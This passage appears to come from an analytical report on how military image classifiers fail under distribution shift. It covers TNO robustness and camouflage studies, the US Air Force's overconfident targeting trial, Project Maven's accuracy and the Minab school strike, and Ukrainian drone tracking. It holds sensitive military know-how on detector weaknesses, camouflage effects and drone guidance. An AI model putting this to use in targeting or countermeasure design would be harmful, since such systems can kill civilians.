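| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 34.8% | 60.0% | 20.9% |
| CLIPA ViT-L | 55.6% | 54.0% | 30.0% |
| PE-Core ViT-B | 70.5% | 47.4% | 33.4% |
| CLIPA ViT-H | 65.2% | 60.4% | 39.4% |
| CLIPA ViT-G | 68.5% | 64.6% | 44.3% |
| PE-Core ViT-L | 81.0% | 60.4% | 48.9% |
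| PE-Core ViT-G | 88.5% | 71.4% | 63.2% |

The third model in the table is almost as robust as PE-Core ViT-L when measured by NAUC, but in actual snow it would give an operator less than half as many correct answers as PE-Core ViT-L.

RN50x4 and ViT-B/16 both scored 34.8% on clear pictures, so comparing their NAUC is fair. RN50x4 is a convolutional network, while ViT-B/16 is a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the picture to each other from its first layers. The transformer lost much less accuracy in snow. Van Woerden and colleagues suggest that scattered dots spoil most of the small neighbourhoods that a convolutional network examines first, and that its later layers can't correct for this.

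Snow and rain harmed recognition more than bars, grid cells or a solid block covering the same share of the picture. PE-Core ViT-L had an average NAUC of 61.3% for snow and rain and 78.9% for the other three. Part of the reason is probably that snow and rain affect more of the small squares, often 14 pixels on a side, into which these transformers divide a picture. A block covering 30% of the picture leaves most squares untouched, while dots covering the same area mark nearly all of them. Heatmaps for one model also showed its attention spreading to the background when rain covered only 20% of the picture, although the vehicle was still visible.

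Grey dots are a crude substitute for real snow, which also whitens the ground, lies on the vehicle and changes the light. The test includes none of these effects. The average also gives a picture that is 90% covered as much weight as one that is 10% covered, though a soldier would more often see a vehicle that is only lightly obscured.

### Fine-tuning on the vehicles

A zero-shot model is not trained on the photographs an army already has. The TNO team therefore trained CLIPA ViT-L on their 16 photographs of each vehicle type. In one version they trained only a new last layer (the classification head), and in the other they trained the whole network.

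According to the paper's summary, training only the head raised accuracy on clear pictures from 55.6% to 88.0% but lowered the NAUC in snow from 54.0% to 36.0%. The NAUC fell mostly because it is average accuracy across the snow levels divided by accuracy on clear pictures, which rose. Average accuracy in snow barely changed, from 0.540 × 55.6 = 30.0% before the training to 0.360 × 88.0 = 31.7% after it. The paper's results section gives the clear accuracy after training as 84.0%, which matches the gain of 28.4 points stated there. With that figure, average accuracy in snow after training is 30.2%, still about the same as before.

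The same multiplication for the other patterns, using 84.0%, gives these averages.

| Covering | Zero-shot | Head trained | Whole network trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 84.0% | 93.3% |
| Snow | 30.0% | 30.2% | 41.5% |
| Rain | 30.4% | 35.7% | 46.1% |
| Grid cells | 38.4% | 56.6% | 66.3% |
| Bars | 40.0% | 57.8% | 69.3% |
| Advancing block | 42.3% | 62.1% | 70.3% |

Neither kind of training lowered average accuracy under any pattern, but the model with the trained head was less accurate than the zero-shot model in moderate snow. With 30% of the picture covered, its accuracy fell from 84.0% to 43.1%, while the zero-shot model still scored 49.1%, only 6.5 points below its clear accuracy. In the average for snow, this loss was roughly offset by the trained head's large advantage in clear weather. The fully trained network was about as accurate as the zero-shot model or better at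 every level of snow, so an army choosing one of the three would have no reason to prefer the zero-shot model in these conditions.

Earlier research had found the opposite order. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two kinds of training on ten distribution shifts. Training the whole network gave higher in-distribution accuracy than training only the head (85% versus 83%), but lower out-of-distribution accuracy (59% versus 66%).

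Their explanation is that training changes features only in directions that occur in the training pictures. Suppose the right answer is y = 2x₁ + 2x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are two measurements of a picture, and x₂ happens to be zero in every training picture. The pretrained network supplies the feature x₁ + x₂, which the head only needs to multiply by 2. Training the head alone teaches it to do this, and the answer is then right for every picture. Training both at once, with the head starting at zero, changes the feature to 1.6x₁ + x₂ and the head to 1.25. Their product, 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, is still right for every training picture but wrong when x₂ isn't zero.

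Kumar and colleagues propose training the head first and then the whole network. In the example, the head is already at 2 when full training begins, so the error is zero and the weights don't change. On the ten shifts, this order gave accuracy 10 points higher out of distribution and 1 point higher in distribution than training everything at once.

What TNO called full fine-tuning was close to that remedy, which probably explains much of the disagreement. The researchers trained only the head for the first five passes through the photographs, then let the rest of the network change at one two-hundredth of the head's speed. CLIPA's features may also have been less suited to telling military vehicles apart, so changing them had more potential benefit. Kumar and colleagues found that full training can work better when the pretrained features are poor.

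Full fine-tuning can also lower accuracy outright, not just relative to a higher starting point. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives results for a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | Art and other renderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 68.4% | 61.9% | 48.3% | 77.6% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 70.6% | 45.1% | 65.6% |
| Weights averaged | 82.5% | 73.1% | 51.6% | 75.1% |

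Fine-tuning helped on new photographs but hurt on sketches and other renderings, which differ more from the training pictures. The last row uses WiSE-FT, a simple method from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) that averages each weight of the fine-tuned network with the same weight in the zero-shot network. If fine-tuning changed a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, WiSE-FT might set it to 0.25. The method needs no pictures of the new conditions, and in this test it beat ordinary fine-tuning on all four collections. The TNO team did not try it. *TRACER* (2026) and *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) propose newer methods for the same purpose, and both still describe lost robustness as a common result of fine-tuning.

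### Three videos from Ukraine

For their second study, TNO researchers cut 289 pictures of vehicles out of three public videos from the war in Ukraine (*Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026). They labelled the pictures by function, such as troop carrier, truck or self-propelled gun. They used PE-Core ViT-L, the model that had scored 81.0% on the 18 vehicle types, to classify the pictures zero-shot.

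The model scored 81% on the first video, 45% on the second and 88% on the third. Its accuracy over all 289 pictures was about 78%, which would not have revealed the poor result on the second video. The results for the other two videos look as good as those for the clear photographs, but the task was easier because the model had to recognise only a vehicle's function, not its exact type.

The most obvious explanation is the second video's low image quality. Alblas and colleagues did not test this, for example by degrading the other videos to match, so a difference in vehicles or viewing angle could also have contributed. The exact figure is also uncertain because the second video supplied only about 57 pictures, which gives a margin of error of roughly 13 percentage points either way even if every picture is independent. Frames from one video often show the same vehicle from almost the same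 position, so the real margin is wider.

### Searching automatically for systematic errors

The videos were a test case for a larger aim. An army that buys a classifier may know little about its training data and needs to find out where it fails. At present analysts look through the misclassified pictures by hand for patterns. The TNO researchers tried to automate this in five steps:

1. Run the classifier on test pictures and record which answers are right.
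2. Convert each picture into a list of numbers with a CLIP-type model.
3. Subtract from each list the average list for that class of object.
4. Group the pictures whose remaining numbers are similar.
5. Show ten pictures from each group to a language model that accepts images, and ask for five words on what they have in common.

An engineer can then look for groups in which the classifier is often wrong. The third step subtracts the class average from each picture's list of numbers, which is meant to remove the object and leave the surroundings. This assumes that the list is roughly the sum of a part for the object and a part for everything else. If half the pictures of a class show snow, and snow adds 1 to some number in the list, the class average contains 0.5. Subtracting it leaves +0.5 for the snowy pictures and −0.5 for the others, so the two groups separate. If every picture of the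 class shows snow, the average contains the full 1, and subtracting it removes the snow's contribution entirely.

The method worked fairly well on photographs of 93 breeds of dog. It found nine groups, including dogs in snow, dogs on furniture and dogs at shows. The breed classifier was 90% accurate overall but 71% accurate in a group with cluttered backgrounds and blurred pictures. But that group had only 14 pictures, and more than half of all the pictures did not fit any group.

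The researchers also added snow, rain, bars, motion blur or a black block to every test picture, which lowered the classifier's accuracy to 38%. The method then sorted the pictures into three groups: those with bars, those with snow or rain, and those with blur or the block. For the third group, the language model generated "indoor" as well as "blur", but the pictures were not consistently indoors.

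For the Ukrainian vehicles, the groups mostly matched the videos the pictures came from. One group contained almost exactly the pictures from the second video, and the classifier scored 44% on it. The method had isolated the failure, but it described the group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and did not mention the poor image quality. An analyst could have learned as much by calculating the accuracy for each video separately.

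The researchers then pooled 2,197 pictures from three sources: the photographs of 18 types, the Ukrainian videos, and military and civilian vehicles filmed from drones and from the ground in France and Norway. The method found 22 groups, most of which contained pictures from only one source. This resembles the game Name That Dataset, except that the program had not been told to look for the source. The differences between the collections were larger than most of the differences within them. This suggests how much might change between training and use, but it doesn't show that a classifier would fail, because the groups don't depend on whether the classifier's answers were right.

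Alblas and colleagues offer two reasons why the method revealed so little about military pictures. Military vehicles are rare on the web, so the model may represent them poorly. Their surroundings also vary little, so the class average contains much of the background, as in the example with snow in every picture. Even before the subtraction, the model's lists for the Ukrainian pictures did not group consistently by vehicle type. The study doesn't show which reason matters more. Subtracting each video's average instead of each class's might work better for film, but the researchers have not tested this.

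### Camouflage added by an image editor

Camouflage changes the vehicle itself. TNO's third study, *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026), used 360 photographs of 15 types of vehicle without camouflage to fine-tune GroundingDINO, a detector pretrained on pictures and text. The researchers tested it on the seven types for which they could find camouflaged examples.

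The detector scored 86.6 mAP on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on camouflaged ones. Most of the pictures were close-ups taken from the ground, so the detector could usually find the vehicle. Identifying its type was harder, because six of the seven types have a similar turret, hull, barrel and tracks, and the branches or nets covered the details that distinguish them. Reliance on a shortcut such as the background may have contributed to the drop, but hiding these details could lower the score even for a detector that used only the vehicle's appearance.

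The researchers prepared the detector for camouflage without using real photographs of it. They used an image editor with written instructions to add branches, nets or other covers to the 360 training photographs. The editor left the vehicle in place, so each edited picture kept its original label. They compared two editors, Qwen Image Edit and Flux.2 Dev. As a control, they drew parallel black bars across the photographs. The bars hide parts of the vehicle but don't look like camouflage.

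| Added to the training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| Black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| Flux camouflage | 87.3 | 61.4 | 59.1 | 70.4 | 66.5 |
| Qwen camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| Adapted Qwen, 25% of pictures | 86.1 | 67.5 | 68.9 | 74.3 | 76.5 |
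| Adapted Qwen, 50% of pictures | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |
| *Test pictures* | *190* | *303* | *93* | *141* | *69* |

Altered pictures made up a quarter of the training set in every row except the first and the 50% one. Training on Qwen's camouflage recovered 13.1 of the 29.8 points lost, or 44%, and training on black bars recovered 5.8. Training on partly hidden vehicles therefore explains some of Qwen's gain, and realistic leaves and nets seem to explain the rest. Using bars and Qwen's pictures together gave 69.9 again. None of the methods changed the score for vehicles without camouflage much.

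Both editors failed on multi-spectral camouflage, which is meant to hide a vehicle from both the eye and other sensors, such as thermal cameras. Training on Qwen's version lowered the score from 75.4 to 70.9, and training on Flux's lowered it to 66.5. Stein and colleagues suggest that the editors' training images contain few such covers.

They therefore adapted Qwen using 14 real photographs of vehicles under multi-spectral camouflage. They had Qwen remove the camouflage, then trained it to turn each cleaned picture back into the original. With the adapted Qwen, the score rose to 76.5, and to 79.8 when edited pictures made up half of the training set. But that larger share reduced the score on all camouflage to 64.9, five points below the score with ordinary Qwen.

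The evidence for this fix is weak because it comes from only 69 photographs of four types of vehicle. The researchers also compared shares of edited pictures on the test photographs, which favours whichever share happens to score well by chance. Black bars, also at a share of one half, scored 77.3 on multi-spectral camouflage, with a standard deviation of 5.5 over three training runs, so the adapted editor's advantage over bars could be due to chance. Qwen's gain of 20 points on foliage is much larger than the variation between runs, but it also comes from only 93 photographs and one kind of detector.

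Using too many edited pictures made detection worse. A detector trained only on Flux's pictures scored 30.0 on camouflaged vehicles and 28.4 on the others, well below one trained without camouflaged vehicles. The researchers concluded that it had learned to depend on traces of the editing that real photographs lack. Removing the roughly 10% of pictures with visible faults, such as a missing gun barrel, made no consistent difference.

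### Generated pictures and real ones

An image generator can also create whole training pictures. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues, 2026), TNO researchers fine-tuned a generator separately for each of 15 vehicle types, using 8 or 24 real photographs, and produced 150 new pictures per type. They trained a detector on different mixtures of real and generated pictures and tested it on real photographs. The scores are mAP with a lenient rule for box placement, so they can't be compared with the camouflage scores.

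| Training pictures | 8 real photographs per type | 24 real photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Generated only | 48.8 | 57.7 |
| Real only | 62.9 | 83.1 |
| Real and generated | 70.9 | 85.9 |
| Real and simulated from 3D models | 77.8 | 87.9 |
| All three | 79.1 | 88.4 |

Generated pictures added eight points when real ones were very scarce and about three when there were more. Pictures rendered from 3D models helped more, perhaps because the renderer can show a vehicle from any angle, while the generator tended to produce front views whatever instructions it was given. When Fokkinga and colleagues used outlines from the 3D models to guide the generator, the best score with eight real photographs rose to 82.7. But adding 16 real photographs of each type, 240 in total, raised the score by 20 points without any artificial pictures. The test photographs came from the same collection as the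 training ones, so these results are evidence that artificial pictures help when real ones are scarce, but they don't measure whether such pictures help when conditions change.

For changes of conditions, it is still unclear how realistic artificial pictures need to be. Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research in *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* and found that varying artificial pictures widely often helps more than making them realistic. The camouflage results fit this only in part, since unrealistic bars produced less than half the gain that Qwen did. Realism may matter most when engineers know which change to expect, which would explain both findings. The TNO team knew that its test would contain branches, nets and multi-spectral covers, and wrote its instructions to match.

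Hofmeijer and colleagues conclude that adding variety to the training pictures can't guarantee that they will cover the conditions in which an army uses the detector. The army would have to guess what its opponent will use, which might be something no one has thought to simulate, such as dazzle paint. The researchers also report that a small number of real photographs often considerably improves a detector trained on artificial ones, possibly by correcting shortcuts that exist only in the artificial pictures.

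## US Air Force and Project Maven: low accuracy with high confidence

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer on the US Air Force staff, described a trial of an experimental target recognition program. The program was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence scores implied that it was right 90% of the time. Users can compensate for a classifier's frequent errors if its confidence drops when it is wrong, but in this trial it evidently did not. Project Maven, the Pentagon's main program for finding objects in drone and satellite images, has also lost much of its accuracy in new surroundings, though the published figures don't include its software's confidence.

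### One missile at an angle, several from above

The news site Defense One reported Simpson's account in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program's first data came from a sensor that viewed the ground at a slant and searched for one surface-to-surface missile. Its next data came from a second sensor that looked almost straight down and searched for several missiles. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the result can't show which change caused the failure. The change in angle alone might have been enough, since a 45° change cut accuracy to 26% in Shaya's radar tests.

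Simpson gave the accuracy as "maybe about 25 percent". The public account doesn't include the number of test images, the type of model, the list of categories or how the program's confidence was measured. It is hard to say how bad 25% is without the list of categories, because guessing at random would score about 25% with four types of missile but only about 2.5% with 40. Air Force Times later wrote that the program got this score in real conditions, but Simpson described a test with a second sensor, not use in the field.

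Simpson said the fault lay with the training data, not the algorithm. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, similarly told Defense One that a program becomes brittle when its training data has too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Armed forces can't easily correct this, because they may have plenty of overhead images of a Russian or Chinese missile and almost none from other angles.

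Better data would probably have raised the accuracy. It is less likely to have fixed the overconfidence, which could return when the model was given images from another unfamiliar sensor.

### Why confidence can stay high

Most classifiers turn their scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

probability of category k = e^(score of k) / sum of e^(score) over all categories

Suppose a network knows three types of missile launcher and gives a picture the scores 4.0, 1.1 and 1.1. The exponentials are 54.6, 3.0 and 3.0, so softmax gives the first type 54.6 / 60.6 = 90%. If a new sensor weakens the evidence for every type and the scores fall to 1.0, −1.9 and −1.9, the first type still gets 90%, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. An operator might have recognized from the three-point drop that the picture was unusual, but the percentages don't show it.

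The probabilities also have to add up to 100% across the categories the network was trained on. If the picture shows a fuel truck, the probabilities for the three launchers still add up to 100%, because "none of these" isn't an option. The network could give each launcher 33% to indicate doubt, but it wasn't trained to do so, since every training picture showed one of the three. Engineers can add a fourth category for other objects, but the network learns that category from examples too, and a new object may look more like a launcher than like any of those examples.

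Training pushes a network's confidence up. Once the network classifies all its training pictures correctly, training can lower the loss further just by making the scores larger. Doubling the scores above to 8.0, 2.2 and 2.2 raises the probability from 90% to 99.4% and cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.006. If the network gives the same scores to a picture it gets wrong, doubling them raises the probability of the wrong answer to 99.4%.

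Simpson's program may instead have scored each category separately, as many detectors do. All the scores can then be low at once, which lets the detector report that nothing matches, but an unfamiliar object can still score highly if it shares a feature with a missile.

### Measuring the gap

A classifier is well calibrated if it is right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence, 60% of the time when it states 60%, and so on. To measure this, engineers sort the answers into groups of similar confidence and calculate the expected calibration error:

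calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy of the group − average confidence of the group|

If Simpson's program gave every answer a confidence of 90%, there would be one group and the error would be |25 − 90| = 65 percentage points. If 90% was the average confidence, the error would be at least 65 points. For example, the program might have given 80 answers a confidence of 95% and got 15 of them right, and given another 20 a confidence of 70% and got 10 right. The gaps would then be 76.25 and 20 points, and the error would be 0.8 × 76.25 + 0.2 × 20 = 65 points.

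Good calibration doesn't make a classifier accurate. A program that was right 25% of the time and always reported 25% confidence would have no calibration error. It would identify no more missiles than Simpson's did, but users would see its low confidence and be unlikely to act on its answers.

The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number before applying softmax. Engineers choose the number that makes confidence match accuracy on held-out pictures. This works for pictures from the same source, but a new source may need a quite different number, and finding it takes labelled pictures from that source. With few categories, there may be no number that works. Among three categories, the most likely one always gets at least 33%, so scaling could not lower the launcher network's confidence to 25%.

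The woodland classifier described at the start had no calibration error on held-out pictures, so there would have been no error for temperature scaling to correct. Its calibration error was 67 points when the pairing of vehicles and ground was reversed.

### What it costs to let a classifier decline

Engineers can set a classifier to withhold its answer and send the picture to an analyst when its confidence is below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the woodland classifier would answer only when the object's shape and the ground around it supported the same label.

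| | Same source as training | Pairing reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures sent to an analyst | 14% | 86% |
| Confidence on the rest | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy on the rest | 99.4% | 32% |

On the new source, the threshold filters out most of the wrong answers. An operator would trust the remaining answers most, but two thirds of them are wrong, because when both cues agree on this source, both are usually misleading.

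The threshold has a drawback even when nothing has changed. In the first column, the classifier leaves 14 of every 100 tanks unlabeled. An analyst must take time to check those pictures, or the army misses the tanks.

The right confidence threshold depends on how bad a false identification is compared with sending the picture to an analyst. If it is five times as bad, the program should answer only when the chance of error is below one in five, so the threshold should be 80%. An answer with 90% confidence would pass. If that confidence is accurate, the expected loss is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, against 1 for sending the picture to an analyst. But if such answers are right only 25% of the time, the expected loss is 0.75 × 5 = 3.75, and the threshold lets through pictures that should have gone to an analyst.

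A separate check can flag unfamiliar pictures, for instance by measuring how far a picture's features lie from those of the nearest training pictures. Engineers might set the threshold at a distance that 95% of held-out pictures fall within. The check then sets aside 5% of ordinary pictures, including about 5 of every 100 targets. It also depends on the features the network has learned. If these mostly describe grass, the check will flag a familiar tank on new ground but miss an unknown vehicle on familiar grass.

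A model can classify an unfamiliar picture correctly. When the TNO team grouped its Ukrainian vehicle pictures by similarity in 2026, the groups mostly matched the three videos, but the model did badly on only one of them. In Simpson's trial, an ideal check for unfamiliar pictures would have flagged every picture from the second sensor, including the quarter that the program got right. This would have prevented the confident errors, but it would also have left the Air Force with no working recogniser for that sensor until it had collected new training data.

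The Air Force could tell that this data was unfamiliar from the change in sensor and angle alone. Software can check for such changes by comparing the recorded sensor and angle with those in the training set, as Shaya proposed for radar angles, though the partial-library effect means it has to do so for every candidate vehicle. This check would miss snow, camouflage and anything else that isn't recorded with the image.

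### Project Maven's accuracy figures

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects, because it had far more video than people to watch it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do* distinguishes between two things the name now covers. The first is a set of recognition models that label objects in images, and accuracy figures refer to these models. The second is the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir, which puts those labels on a map with many other kinds of intelligence and helps staff choose targets and weapons. Most claims about Maven's speed refer to this platform.

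The best-known figures come from a Bloomberg report of February 2024. Its opening, which appears in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024), describes a 2020 exercise in which an AI program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite images and soldiers confirmed the choice. Air Force Times, citing Pentagon data in the Bloomberg report, puts Maven's accuracy at roughly 60%, compared with 84% for human analysts, and at less than 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) applies the figure of less than 30% to desert terrain where the weather can abruptly change the landscape, so the details have changed in retelling, as they did with the tank story.

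These figures are old, and it was never clear exactly what they measured. A model that finds a truck in 60% of a video's frames is 60% accurate per frame but 100% accurate per truck. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, an interview with Hendrix (2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who published a history of the programme in 2026, explains that this difference mattered to Maven's first users. The early software judged each frame separately, so its labels flickered on and off, which distracted the analysts so much that they soon stopped using it.

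If 60% is the share of objects the software found, an analyst who checks only what it marked can reject false alarms but won't find the 40% it missed.

Older figures disagree for a similar reason. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* repeats an early report of about 80% accuracy one week into combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) says that, according to Manson's book, more than half of the early detections in Somalia were wrong. Both figures could be true of the same software. If it found 80 of 100 vehicles and also marked 100 other things as vehicles, it would have found 80% of the vehicles, but 56% of its detections would be wrong.

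The clearest sign of distribution shift is in the Economist's review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026). Models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. The models may have relied on the background, but jungle also hides people, and the cameras, clothing and flying heights may have differed too. Nobody seems to have run the background-only test that would separate these causes.

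The models faced another shift in Ukraine in 2022. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that they weren't adapted to Ukraine, to snow or to tanks. The Americans gathered more satellite images and had technology companies retrain the models overnight, and the models then began to find vehicles in the long Russian column outside Kyiv. They also had trouble with destroyed tanks whose turrets had been blown off. A single model might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, and the programme cut more than 1,500 models down to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

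Long after that, Maven still produced ten false detections per square kilometre. If it searched 100 square kilometres containing 50 military vehicles and found 60% of them, analysts would receive 30 correct detections and 1,000 false ones. Only about 3% of the alerts would be real, so a model with a respectable detection rate can still leave people with most of the work.

Maven has also sometimes outperformed people. In one drone video, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking towards the target of an imminent strike, and the software found him in less than a second. In Somalia, it spotted someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had seen. These are single cases, and people remember them better than the many false alarms, but they explain why commanders kept using software with such poor scores.

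Newer public figures are mostly about speed. CSIS credits the platform with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, ten times what was possible before, and says the platform has improved dramatically since 2024. CSIS gives no new accuracy figures for the recognition models, though they may well be much better now, since the methods and the supply of training images have improved. Manson reports less progress on attack drones, where a model has to work without an analyst. Maven's models could sometimes recognise Chinese destroyers, but spray on the lens of a drone boat could make them lose track of a ship.

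### What the rules require

US policy on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Manson points out to Hendrix that this is weaker than officials' frequent promise that a human will always be in the loop. The 2023 version, Directive 3000.09, also calls for realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including against opponents who take countermeasures. It sets no minimum accuracy and no limit on calibration error.

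Whether such rules apply to Maven depends on whether it counts as a weapons system. Pentagon officials first presented it as an intelligence tool, which would put it outside a policy on weapons. General Chris Donahue, who expanded its use in support of Ukraine, agreed with Manson that it is a weapons system. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Maven Smart System to become a formal acquisition programme with its own place in the budget. That status brings longer-term funding and oversight, but it doesn't determine how accurate the recognition models must be, or under which conditions.

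Manson says the Pentagon's current push to adopt AI faster comes with a requirement for testing, and that the public needs examples of what this testing looks like. Simpson's trial suggests checking whether the testing includes a second sensor. In that trial, a test with a second sensor exposed both the low accuracy and the false confidence, which a test on held-out data from the first sensor would probably have missed.

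### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Nothing published so far suggests that a recognition model mistook a picture of a school for one of a military building, though many people blamed AI.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as military. Satellite images showed walls between the school and the compound by about 2017, and a football pitch and playground markings in 2018. In 2019, a US analyst noted changes at the site in a system that wasn't connected to the targeting database, according to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*. Three sources told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency",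 officials later ignored repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The warnings were built into the software that staff used to prepare targets.

Early accounts blamed only people. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former officials said that analysts had missed the changes in the images and that AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found excessive reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and old images. The Straits Times summarised the Bloomberg investigation in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected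 the Maven Smart System to detect outdated or conflicting intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added tools that re-check the intelligence behind a target.

Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, so the software's exact role in the strike remains uncertain. But a recommendation based on an old database entry is a different failure from a misread image and needs a different remedy. Even a perfect classifier would have saved the school only if someone had run it on a recent image and compared the result with the database. Albergotti's sources say reviewers could have requested a computer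 comparison of old and new images, and that it is unclear whether anyone did.

The strike partly resembles Simpson's trial, in which his program reported high confidence without any basis. The staff at Central Command seem to have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the software had checked.

In other strikes, nobody can tell whether a recognition model was involved. A US strike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A Central Command official had said that Maven helped find targets for that night's strikes, more than 85 in all. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that AI had played a part, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the official had meant. Without records of which strikes used a model, the military can't calculate how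 often its models are wrong in use, or feed those errors back into training.

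## Ukraine: drones, repainted trucks and constant retraining

Software on Ukrainian attack drones can keep a drone aimed at a target a person has chosen (tracking) and can find and name objects in the picture (recognition). Tracking has reportedly raised the drones' hit rate from 10–20% to 70–80%. But tracking hardly depends on training data, so the higher hit rate is weak evidence of how well recognition handles distribution shift. In spring 2026, Russian forces began painting supply trucks in black and white stripes that Ukraine's recognition models had probably never seen. No one has published a measurement of the stripes' effect. Ukraine generally responds to such changes by continually collecting combat video and retraining its models.

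### Following an object and naming it

A simple tracker starts when the pilot marks a truck on the screen. The software saves the small image patch under the mark. In the next frame, it compares the saved patch with every nearby patch of the same size by subtracting them pixel by pixel, squaring the differences and adding them up. Suppose three pixels of the truck had values of 80, 120 and 200. A patch with values of 82, 118 and 203 gives a total of 4 + 4 + 9 = 17, and a patch of road with values of 110, 112 and 109 gives 9,245. The software takes the patch with the smallest total as the truck's new position, steers the drone towards it and saves that patch for the next comparison.

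This procedure doesn't depend on the object being a truck, so it would work as well on a haystack or on a vehicle that nobody had ever photographed. Trackers instead fail when small errors add up from frame to frame until the patch slides off the truck onto the road, or when the tracker jumps to another vehicle that passes in front.

Real products are more elaborate. CSIS's 2025 report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, based on dozens of interviews with officials and drone makers, describes a demonstration by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The company's module, a camera with a small computer, costs $50 to $100. When the pilot flips a switch, one algorithm follows the chosen truck, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the truck's outline.

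A recogniser can mark a truck before any person notices it. It relies on what it learned in training, so it is vulnerable to every kind of distribution shift, from snow to a new viewing angle.

### What the performance figures measure

| Reported figure | Job | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate up from 10–20% to 70–80% | Tracking and steering | Whether the pilot chose the right target |
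| Range up from 300 metres to about one kilometre | Recognition | How often the software is right |
| 70% of enemy targets found in drone video | Recognition | How many false alarms it raises |

The hit rates come from CSIS and describe last-mile guidance, which takes over once the pilot has confirmed a target. Much of the gain comes from no longer needing a radio link. Russian jammers can cut the link within 200 to 300 metres of a valuable vehicle, and even a working link can lag by two or three seconds, while a truck at 60 km/h travels 33 to 50 metres. The number of drones used per target fell from eight or nine to one or two. This fits the hit rates, since if each drone hits with probability p, a hit takes 1/p drones on average, or about eight at 12% and 1.3 at 75%.

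How much guidance helps depends on the pilot. CSIS estimates that it raises the hit rate by a factor of three to four, but also reports that very skilled pilots hit 30–50% of the time without it. For them, the factor would be 1.4 to 2.7. These estimates come from interviews, partly with companies that sell such software, and not from a controlled test. If the rate with guidance counts only drones that had already locked on, while the rate without it counts every drone launched, part of the gain comes from the difference in counting.

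The recognition range is a distance and doesn't measure accuracy. With a camera that spreads a 60° view over 1,280 pixels, a truck seven metres long covers about 26 pixels at 300 metres and 8 at one kilometre. Eight pixels may be enough to find a vehicle but is hardly enough to identify its type. Better lenses could have extended the range as much as better models did. CSIS also gives a range of up to two kilometres in the best conditions, and lists decoys, camouflage, fog and dense towns among the remaining obstacles.

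The 70% figure comes from the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* and refers to Avengers, a system that searches more than 100,000 drone video streams a month. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, and Project Maven's ten false detections per square kilometre show how much that can matter. Calculating a share of all targets also requires knowing how many there were. If that total comes from people who labelled the same video, a gun that both they and the software overlooked doesn't count as missed.

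UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that the ministry had already given the 70% figure in 2025. Perhaps the models have not improved since, or have improved only as fast as the targets became harder to see.

### From roadside cameras to drones

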